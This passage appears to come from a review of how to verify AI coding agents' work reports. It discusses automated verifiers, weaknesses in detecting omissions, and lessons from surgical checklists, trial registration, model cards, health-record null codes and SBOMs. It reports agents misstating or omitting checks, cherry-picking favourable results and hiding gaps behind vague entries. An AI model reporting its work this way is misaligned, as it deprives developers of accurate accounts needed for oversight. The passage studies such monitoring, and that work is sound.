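Yang and colleagues use macro-F1 to summarise these counts. Accuracy would be a poor summary because most of the claims were faithful, so a checker that approved everything would be right 79 percent of the time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. It is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The checker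 that approved everything would score about 44 percent, compared with 80.42 percent for the single question and 93.06 percent for FaithDetector.

In one report, an agent said that a list had infinite scroll, which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the single question did not. In another report, the agent said that installing some packages had generated a particular file. FaithDetector flagged this because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, whereas the human annotators accepted it as a normal effect of the command. Both positions are reasonable, so a team would have to decide how much inference to allow in a "checked" entry.

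FaithDetector differs from the single question in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it helped. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The reports come from public projects with good records, which are probably the easiest kind to check.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, separate the record check from the support check more strictly. In their verifier, SAURON, one model searches the execution record and the final state of the files and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. Another step fetches the source and tests the claim against it. SAURON then accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims are enough to support it. In one example, an assistant told a user that it had updated a spending report as asked. The saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases,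 but the account data the assistant had retrieved came to $1,832.48.

The researchers planted faults in 637 copies of such tasks and paired each with a sound copy. SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the sound copies. A verifier that read only the agent's final response caught 51 percent and raised false alarms on 68 percent, so it flagged sound copies more often than faulty ones. With the full execution record, it caught 84 percent and raised false alarms on 13 percent. In a separate test, SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the execution record, and by only 0.03 without the step that confirms claims against their sources. Access to the record seems to matter most, at least for these tasks, which all came from one agent working as a personal assistant.

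SAURON has the same fault as the yes-or-no verdict for checking agents described earlier, because it marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before settling it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead uses four outcomes: the requirement holds, the evidence refutes it, nobody can check it in the available environment, or the check itself broke down. It also separates requirements about the record from requirements about the world, and does not let evidence about the record settle a requirement about the world. Under this scheme, the right verdict on whether the provider ignores a repeated charge would be that nobody could check it.

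### Finding what is missing

FaithDetector checks only the statements in a report, so the payment agent could pass by writing "Retries now carry an idempotency key" and nothing else. AI verifiers are generally much worse at noticing omissions than at checking what is stated.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI verifiers detect errors and omissions in medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and measured the share of pairs in which a verifier gave the flawed note the lower score. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across eight designs, verifiers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The researchers suspect that verifiers do worse on omissions because a question like "Is anything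 missing?" gives a model no text to examine.

Verifiers that find more omissions can also raise more false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested verifiers on reasoning with missing steps. They found 31 percent of the omissions with a general prompt and 79 percent with a prompt that listed types of error, with false alarms at 20 percent in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but verifiers also raised false alarms on half of the sound examples. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked three models to correct lists of acceptable answers. The largest found 38 percent of the missing entries, compared with 10 and 15 percent for the others, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already correct.

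Fox and colleagues did better by having a model first list the facts that the consultation established, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version found 24.6 percent of the flawed notes with 2.7 percent false alarms, and another found 36.9 percent with 6.2 percent. Both versions still missed most of the flawed notes. But the improvement supports the idea behind required fields, because a list of items turns "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions with definite answers. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models often failed to notice where researchers had deleted text from documents, but did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. A line reading "Integration test:" with nothing after it is a placeholder of this kind, but somebody must know about the integration test to put the line there.

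A program can find omissions without any AI if a team can list the required checks in advance. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) committed to a list of 30 simulated sales before running them. Their program confirmed that the set was complete when all 30 records were present. When they withheld one, it reported that the coverage was inconclusive, even though the other 29 were genuine and unaltered. The program can't detect a sale that was never on the list.

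Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that protecting a log from changes doesn't make it complete. Signatures can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that every event has one. A single unapproved email refutes a claim such as "a person approves every external email". To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record of every email sent that comes from somewhere other than the agent, such as the mail server. If the auditor has neither, the verdict should be "undecidable".

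### What disappears when records get shorter

A report with accurate entries can still mislead if a later summary drops the status of each entry. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent then works from that summary. Developers call this compaction.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) traces one case in Claude Code. In July 2026, a script was sending queries to an online service. Two queries returned results, which appeared on the screen, but a timeout killed the script before it saved them to a file. A summary of the session recorded both queries as completed, with their results, but left out that the script had been killed. A new session, running on a different model, took over the summary and treated the two results as confirmed, as did a separate chat in which the user mentioned them. When someone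 later opened the file, it contained only 11 failed queries.

The summary reported results that had appeared on the screen but omitted that they came from an interrupted script. The account draws on one heavy user and one main case, along with three looser parallels from the same two days, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Its proposed remedy would take little effort. The software should keep each command's exit code, the number that shows whether it ended normally, next to the output, and label anything from an abnormal ending as unconfirmed.

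*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs of agents that worked from such summaries. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. The agents could not distinguish entries based on real observations from those the summarising model had inferred. Because the analysis started from failed runs, it can't show how often following a summary goes well. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history and deleting those without support.

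Shortening a report does less damage when the reader can see that something is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Claude model received a summary about 37 times shorter than the 2,000 facts it replaced, then answered questions about 20 of them. It got eight right and reported that the other twelve facts were no longer available. An agent can look up a fact that it recognizes as missing, but it has no reason to look if it reads only "payments tested" where an earlier report had "integration test not run, no password".

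Yang and colleagues recommend that progress records keep established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately. A required format makes this easier because a program can copy the "failed" and "not verified" fields word for word into the next session, leaving only the rest for a model to summarise.

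## Experience with required forms in medicine, science and software

Hospitals, medical journals and software suppliers have used required forms for many years. Their experience shows what people do with a form once it has become routine, which short experiments on agents cannot show.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through at three points. At the sign-in, before anaesthesia, they confirm who the patient is and which operation is planned. At the time-out, just before the first incision, they confirm both again and discuss the expected risks. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves, they count the instruments and sponges. Usually somebody also ticks the items on a form.

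*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist and found much smaller reductions. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

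The two results are hard to compare because Ontario's rates were lower to begin with and neither study assigned hospitals to the checklist at random. One plausible reason for the gap is that a province-wide policy can put a form in every operating theatre without getting every team to do what it lists.

Studies of how teams use the checklist support this. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* summarises an earlier observational study by Vogts and colleagues, who recorded both how often each stage took place and how many of its items the team covered:

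| Stage | Took place, per 100 operations | Average share of items covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 99 | 56% |
| Time-out | 94 | 69% |
| Sign-out | 2 | 40% |

A form with a single box for "sign-in done" would have been accurate for nearly every operation, even though teams skipped almost half of the items. The paediatric unit completed the sign-out at the end of the operation in 56.9 percent of 267 cases, slightly more often than either of the other two stages, but completed the whole checklist in only 38.6 percent.

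Hospitals' own reports and records can hide skipped checklist steps. Colorado hospitals reported that the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore sent trained observers, who submitted 854 observations from ten hospitals. Teams did not fully follow the checklist, and compliance varied by surgical specialty. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched operations at a children's hospital whose records showed full completion of the steps before the incision, and saw teams leave items out.

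People are sometimes willing to admit a gap. In *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland*, a survey of practice in 2010, 45.2 percent of respondents said that their hospital "never or rarely" completed the sign-out, and about 90 percent said that it completed the sign-in very often or almost always. Vogts and colleagues' figures show that such answers can miss omissions, because a respondent can truthfully report a sign-in that covered half of the items.

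Counting forms has the same limit. *Improving Healthcare Workers' Adherence to Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that 71 percent of surgical records contained a fully or partly completed checklist before a short training course, and 96 percent did afterwards. The training clearly got more forms into the files, but the files don't show whether more teams counted the sponges.

The checklist also differs from a work report because its main purpose is to prompt the team to act, and the ticks are a by-product. A "checked" field could prompt an agent in the same way. For example, having to enter a result for the integration test might lead it to ask for the password. But this works only if the agent knows the fields before it starts. If it first sees them at the end, they can affect only its account of what it has already done.

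The sign-out figures from Vogts and colleagues suggest that timing could also be a problem for agents' work reports, which are written after the main job is finished. Surgical staff may have another patient waiting, and an agent's instructions or training may push it to finish quickly. A team could reduce the risk of skipped entries by having the agent fill in each one as the check ends, or by having the software keep the task open until every field is filled.

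Coding agents' reports are easier to check than surgical checklists. No machine in an operating theatre records whether the surgeon confirmed the patient's name, so researchers had to watch in person, whereas a coding agent's log shows every test it ran. However, some entries in a work report are more like the spoken items of the checklist. If an agent reports that it "reviewed the retry code for other causes of double charges", the log can show that it opened the file but not that it looked for other causes.

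### Trials that name their outcomes in advance

A clinical trial measures many outcomes in its patients, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly meant to test, and the others are secondary. If researchers choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one makes the treatment look good.

A trial can easily find a benefit to report even when the treatment is useless. If it measures 14 independent outcomes and tests each at the usual 5 percent level, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them, and a 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30 percent, chance of appearing beneficial on at least one. Similarly, an agent asked to speed up the shop's checkout could take 14 timings that vary at random from run to run and report only the one that improved, without falsifying any of them.

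Registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter the planned outcomes in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, before the trial begins. The registry keeps the date of each version, so anybody can later compare the published results with the plan.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered in advance, and 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two showed a benefit.

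Newer drugs might have been less effective, but 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which suggests that selective reporting also played a part. Without registration, researchers could have presented these measures as the main result, and the share of positive trials might have stayed close to its level before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. One was a switch from placebos to stronger comparison treatments, which they rejected because the share of trials that used placebos hardly changed. With 55 trials and a single before-and-after comparison, the study can't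 separate the remaining explanations.

### What happened to the registered outcomes

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether published trial reports matched their plans, as they would if registration worked by itself. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each report with the protocol (the detailed plan written before the trial) or, if no such protocol was public, with the registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

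The reports gave 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes correctly, and 55 percent of the secondary ones. Goldacre and colleagues counted 756 discrepancies. Their published totals show what these were:

| Discrepancy | Number |
|---|---|
| A planned outcome is missing from the report | 386 |
| The report adds a new outcome without declaring it as new | 365 |
| The report changes an outcome from primary to secondary, or the reverse | 5 |

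The number of planned outcomes left out was close to the number of undeclared outcomes added. This undermines two of the journals' defence that they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, because the undeclared additions took up a good deal of that space.

Researchers often have good reasons to change a trial's plan, so a discrepancy isn't proof of bad faith. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately made no judgement about motives or harm, and they counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change. But authors declared only 13.7 percent of the new outcomes as new, so a reader could not tell a sensible change from a convenient one.

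Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and 23 of the letters were published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. An editor at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* replied that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for registry overseers.

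A record made in advance can expose selective reporting, but it doesn't prevent it. It fixes the list of things to report before anybody knows the results, so readers can later see which items are missing and which were added. The registry supplies both the total and the item names that were missing from the earlier report of seven passes.

The timing of a list of checks matters as much as the list itself, because people who write it after the work can leave out whatever failed. Writing it beforehand prevents this, although people can still leave out checks they expect to fail.

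### A list of checks agreed before the task

The agent's counterpart of a registered outcome is a check that the agent and the developer agree on before the work starts. For the payment module, the list might be:

1. Run all 42 payment unit tests on the final version, against the mock provider.
2. Send the same charge twice to the provider's test server, and confirm that it makes only one payment.
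3. Drop the connection during a charge, and confirm that the sale still goes through.

The software around the agent would store the list with a timestamp, where the agent can't edit it. The final report would need one line for each check, with a result or a reason code, and a program would compare the report with the list and the log, so the integration test could no longer be left out. The agent would probably also discover that it lacked the test server's password while somebody could still supply it, before the developer went to lunch.

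COMPare's experience suggests several rules for such a list. The first is to allow changes but require the agent to declare them. An agent often learns what needs testing only after it finds the cause of a bug, so forbidding new checks would make the work worse. In the payment case, the agent might want to add a test that two different purchases never share an idempotency key. It should mark this test as added and give the reason. Goldacre and colleagues followed the same rule in their own study, declaring two outcomes they had added after planning it.

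Each check also needs a precise definition. In one disputed trial, the editors mistook a measurement taken in the fourth week of treatment for one due four weeks after treatment ended. An instruction to "run the load test" could cause the same confusion, since it might mean one minute at 100 charges or an hour at 500. The list should give the command, the environment and the result that counts as a pass.

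There should be only one list. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A coding project could easily end up the same way, with one list in the task description, another in AGENTS.md and a third in the agent's own plan. The agent could then pick whichever list best fits its results, which is the kind of choice the list was supposed to prevent.

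Comparing a plan with a report should take much less effort in software than in medicine. COMPare needed hours because outcomes appear under different names, in tables, appendices and running text. Two researchers and a senior academic checked each trial, and the team still knew of two errors among its 756 discrepancies. If every check on the list has a fixed identifier, a program can do the comparison in seconds.

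Kaplan and Irvin found benefits in 57 percent of the earlier trials and 8 percent of the later ones. A team that introduces agreed lists may similarly see a smaller share of tasks reported as fully successful, and conclude that the agent has become worse when its reports have become more accurate. The team can check this by comparing reports from before and after the change with what later turned out to be true of the code.

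Some work doesn't suit a list of required checks. If a developer asks an agent "Why are some customers charged twice?", neither can say in advance which check will find the cause. Medicine also distinguishes trials that test a stated hypothesis from exploratory work that looks for one. An agent doing exploratory work could label its findings as exploratory, and the team could then agree on a list of checks for the fix.

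### Sections that model developers leave empty

A model card is a document that describes an AI model for potential users. A full card has sections on how the developers trained and evaluated the model, its limitations and its intended uses. The card resembles a work report because the developers describe their own model and some sections are meant for listing its weaknesses.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, though those that did accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. Hugging Face has guidelines on what a card should contain, but developers can leave out any section. The researchers counted a section as filled in if a program found certain keywords for it.

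| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In model cards, developers were about four times as likely to describe how they had made the model as to describe its limitations. Cards for the most popular models covered limitations more often, but most still had no section on them. The gap widened over time as developers filled in the training section more often and most of the other sections less often.

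The effort required, rather than concealment, probably explains much of this omission. Hugging Face's research had found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. A developer can copy the training settings from a file, but can't describe a weakness unless somebody has looked for one. Likewise, an agent can copy its "checked" entries from its tool output, but it has to work out what belongs under "not verified".

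The environmental section was the least used. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 seem to have got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and also write part of its card. Developers rarely wrote the section by hand, which is another reason to let software fill in the totals, the exit codes and the version that the agent tested.

A filled section can still lack the information it is meant to hold. Evaluation sections appeared in 15.4 percent of the model cards, and an automatic topic analysis found evaluation results in only 26.9 percent of those sections, or about 4 percent of all cards. The analysis may have missed some results, and a few cards could have given them under another heading. Even so, a count of completed sections would badly overstate how many developers reported their models' performance.

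The limitations sections had a different weakness. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 percent of the sections that existed contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. Such a disclaimer protects the developer and would fit almost any model. An agent does the same thing when it writes "Further testing is recommended before release" under "not verified" in every report.

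Model cards are weak evidence about a mandated format because developers could skip sections without penalty, so the cards show what people volunteer. If a format were enforced, developers would probably fill the sections they would otherwise skip with entries like the disclaimer, at least at first.

### Reasons for a missing value in health records

Blank fields were a problem in hospital records long before AI agents wrote reports. If a patient's record has no entry for allergies, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. A doctor who wrongly assumes the patient has none could prescribe a dangerous drug.

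HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, deals with this by giving software a list of codes for missing values. The third version of its main standard calls them null flavours. Its newer standard, FHIR, has a similar list called data-absent-reason. The table gives the most relevant codes, with a possible use for each in the payment agent's report:

| Reason the value is missing | Null flavour | FHIR code | Example for a coding agent |
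|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody here knows it | UNK | unknown | Whether the provider keeps keys for more than a day |
| Somebody asked, but the person didn't know | ASKU | asked-unknown | The developer doesn't know either |
| Nobody asked | NASK | not-asked | The agent never asked for the password |
| Nobody did the test | – | not-performed | The integration test |
| Somebody is withholding it for privacy or security | MSK | masked | Test output that contains card numbers |
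| It should be available later | NAV | temp-unknown | A long load test is still running |
| The question doesn't apply | NA | not-applicable | A database check on a change to the website's colours |
| A technical error prevented a result | – | error | The test crashed halfway |

The null flavours also include a general code, NI, for "no information", which says nothing about the reason.

The codes are useful because each one suggests a different next step. A developer who reads "not performed" can run the test. One who reads "not asked" learns that a short answer from him might have solved the problem, and one who reads "masked" learns that he needs permission to see the value. In the payment example, "not performed" and "not asked" are both true, but "not asked" reflects worse on the agent. A good format would allow both codes or require the agent to say what it tried before giving up.

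The "error" code addresses a mistake that agents make. A check that crashed has neither passed nor failed, and an agent limited to those two options may choose the wrong one or leave the check out. The code would have suited the earlier case of the killed script, whose partial results a later session treated as confirmed.

In FHIR, a medical observation may also give a reason for a missing value only if the value is missing. A program can apply the same rule to a work report and reject an entry that contains both "passed" and "not run", or neither.

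Some reason codes are much easier to verify than others. The log shows whether the agent ran a test, and the conversation shows whether it asked for the password, but nothing shows whether it "knew" how long the provider keeps keys. If reviewers check only the verifiable codes, agents that try to avoid trouble will learn to enter "unknown". A catch-all like NI ("no information") makes this easier because it is never wrong. A team should leave it out or treat it like a blank.

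### Known unknowns in lists of software components

Software suppliers have a rule much like the "not verified" field, and researchers have counted how often people follow it. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components, including code its developers took from others. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its SBOMs to see whether any of its programs contain that component.

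In response to a presidential order, the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven data fields, including each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies (the other components it relies on). SBOM authors often don't know all the dependencies, so the document's rule on "known unknowns" requires them to distinguish a component that has no further dependencies from one whose dependencies they don't know. Unless the author states that the list is complete, the reader should assume it is incomplete.

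This last part keeps readers from assuming that a blank means there is nothing to report, and it lets authors earn more trust simply by declaring the list complete. The document also asked buyers to tolerate occasional errors, though not "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance".

Few software bills of materials (SBOMs) include a statement of whether they are complete. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 77,092 SBOMs from public code repositories. CycloneDX, one of the two common file formats, has a field for this statement, but only 59 of the 61,691 files in that format used it, about one in a thousand. The dependency field was missing from 52.9 percent of all the SBOMs. Nearly half of the collection came from a single automated project, but without those files the figure is still 42.3 percent.

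Zięba-Kozarzewski found 4,855 other files that had the dependency field but no usable entry in it. Trivy, a popular tool that generates SBOMs, left the field out of only 4.4 percent of its CycloneDX files, but 75.1 percent of them did not establish a single dependency. A checker that looked only for the field would pass most of these files.

Results for the supplier field were even worse. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects with GitHub's built-in tool, and none met the 2021 minimum because the supplier was missing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the supplier in 0.0 percent of cases for all three tools it compared. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports a much better result for a fourth tool, sbom-tool, which averaged 79.27 percent on this field across three programming languages.

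When the same field is missing from every file, the tools that wrote the files are a more likely cause than authors hiding something. Zięba-Kozarzewski found that the tool explained between 41 and 65 percent of the variation in missing dependency fields, depending on how finely he distinguished the tools, while the file format explained almost none. Tools tend to specialise in certain programming languages, so part of this may be due to the language. Similarly, a missing entry in an agent's report may reflect the software around the model more than the model itself. A team that finds the "not verified" field always blank should check whether the template passes it on before suspecting the agent.

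Tools can also fill in a field without telling the reader much. *Mind the Gap* examined a newer field that records the stage at which an SBOM was generated. Only one of its three tools filled it in, always with "pre-build". That entry may well be accurate, but because it is always the same, it can't help a reader distinguish one of the tool's SBOMs from another.

### When a reader takes a blank as good news

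Under the 2021 rule, readers should treat a missing dependency as unknown, but some software treats it as nonexistent. To decide which flaws to fix first, a program may follow the dependencies from the main application and ignore any component that it can't reach. If the SBOM lists no dependencies, the program ignores nearly every component.

Zięba-Kozarzewski calculated the effect. In a typical SBOM with too few dependencies, this reading would discard 96.4 percent of the components. Across 1,901 such files, the discarded components contained 29 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. He also tried it in a working system that ranks flaws. The system multiplied each flaw's score by 1 if the component was reachable, by 0.5 if this was unknown and by 0 if it was unreachable. In a test on 18 SBOMs, it suppressed five of 14 known-exploited flaws, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw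 in a logging component. When the system treated the missing links as unknown, all five came back. (The test is an illustration, and 18 files can't show how often this happens.)

A program might merge an agent's repair automatically if the "failed" and "not verified" fields in its work report are both empty. But an agent that crashed before filling in the fields would leave the same blanks as one that had checked everything. The program should merge only when both fields contain an explicit "none", and treat a blank as unknown.

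In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners revised the rules for software bills of materials. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026) drops the term "known unknowns", which organisations had found ambiguous. If a required value is missing, the SBOM's author should now state whether they don't know it or are withholding it, which matches the distinction between "unknown" and "masked" in health records. The buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential information.

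Under the revision, a company that doesn't find a component in an SBOM should also be able to conclude that a flaw in that component doesn't affect it. Under the 2021 rule, a missing entry meant that the component's presence was unknown, unless the author declared otherwise. The change makes the list far more useful to the reader, but also far more dangerous if it has gaps. CISA argues that better tools now make full coverage feasible, but the counts above give reason to wait before relying on it, though they mostly describe files from before the revision.

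A team that designs a report format has to decide whether a blank field means "none". It could let a blank under "failed" mean "no failures" once a program fills that field from the log, but it should not treat a blank under "not verified" the same way, because nobody can yet guarantee that list is complete.

CISA also replaced the supplier field with "component producer", because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as the supplier. That ambiguity may partly explain the field's poor record. "Failed" could have the same problem if some agents include failures that existed before their change and others don't.

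### Whether a record existed, and whether anyone looked

The five cases differ in whether there was something independent to check the form against, and in whether anyone checked. Both differences matter for agents.

| Form | Independent record | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | None, unless an observer is present | Researchers, at a few hospitals |
| Trial report | The protocol or registry entry | Researchers; journals inconsistently |
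| Model card | Partly: others can test a model they can download | Liang and colleagues counted sections, not accuracy |
| Missing-value codes | For some codes, such as "not performed" | Depends on the hospital |
| SBOM | The software itself | Researchers; CISA leaves checks of completeness out of its minimum |

Most trial reports departed from their public record, because the journals mostly left it to others to compare the two. The NHLBI trials may be the exception. Their outcomes were registered, and the funder was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the trials published after 2000, whereas most earlier trials had been left to the investigators. The funder's involvement is one reason Kaplan and Irvin can't credit registration alone. The pattern also fits the idea that a record changes behaviour only when someone with influence looks at it.

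Experience with software bills of materials (SBOMs) suggests that omissions can go unchecked even when checking would be simple. A short program can detect a missing dependency field, yet tens of thousands of files lack one. Many of the people who wrote those files did not have to follow the US rules, and probably few readers rejected a file.

For coding agents, a program can compare every report with the execution log, which would satisfy the audit condition for the entries that the log covers. Unless the team also agrees on the checks beforehand, the agent chooses what to list in the "not verified" field, much as developers choose what to list in the limitations section of a model card.
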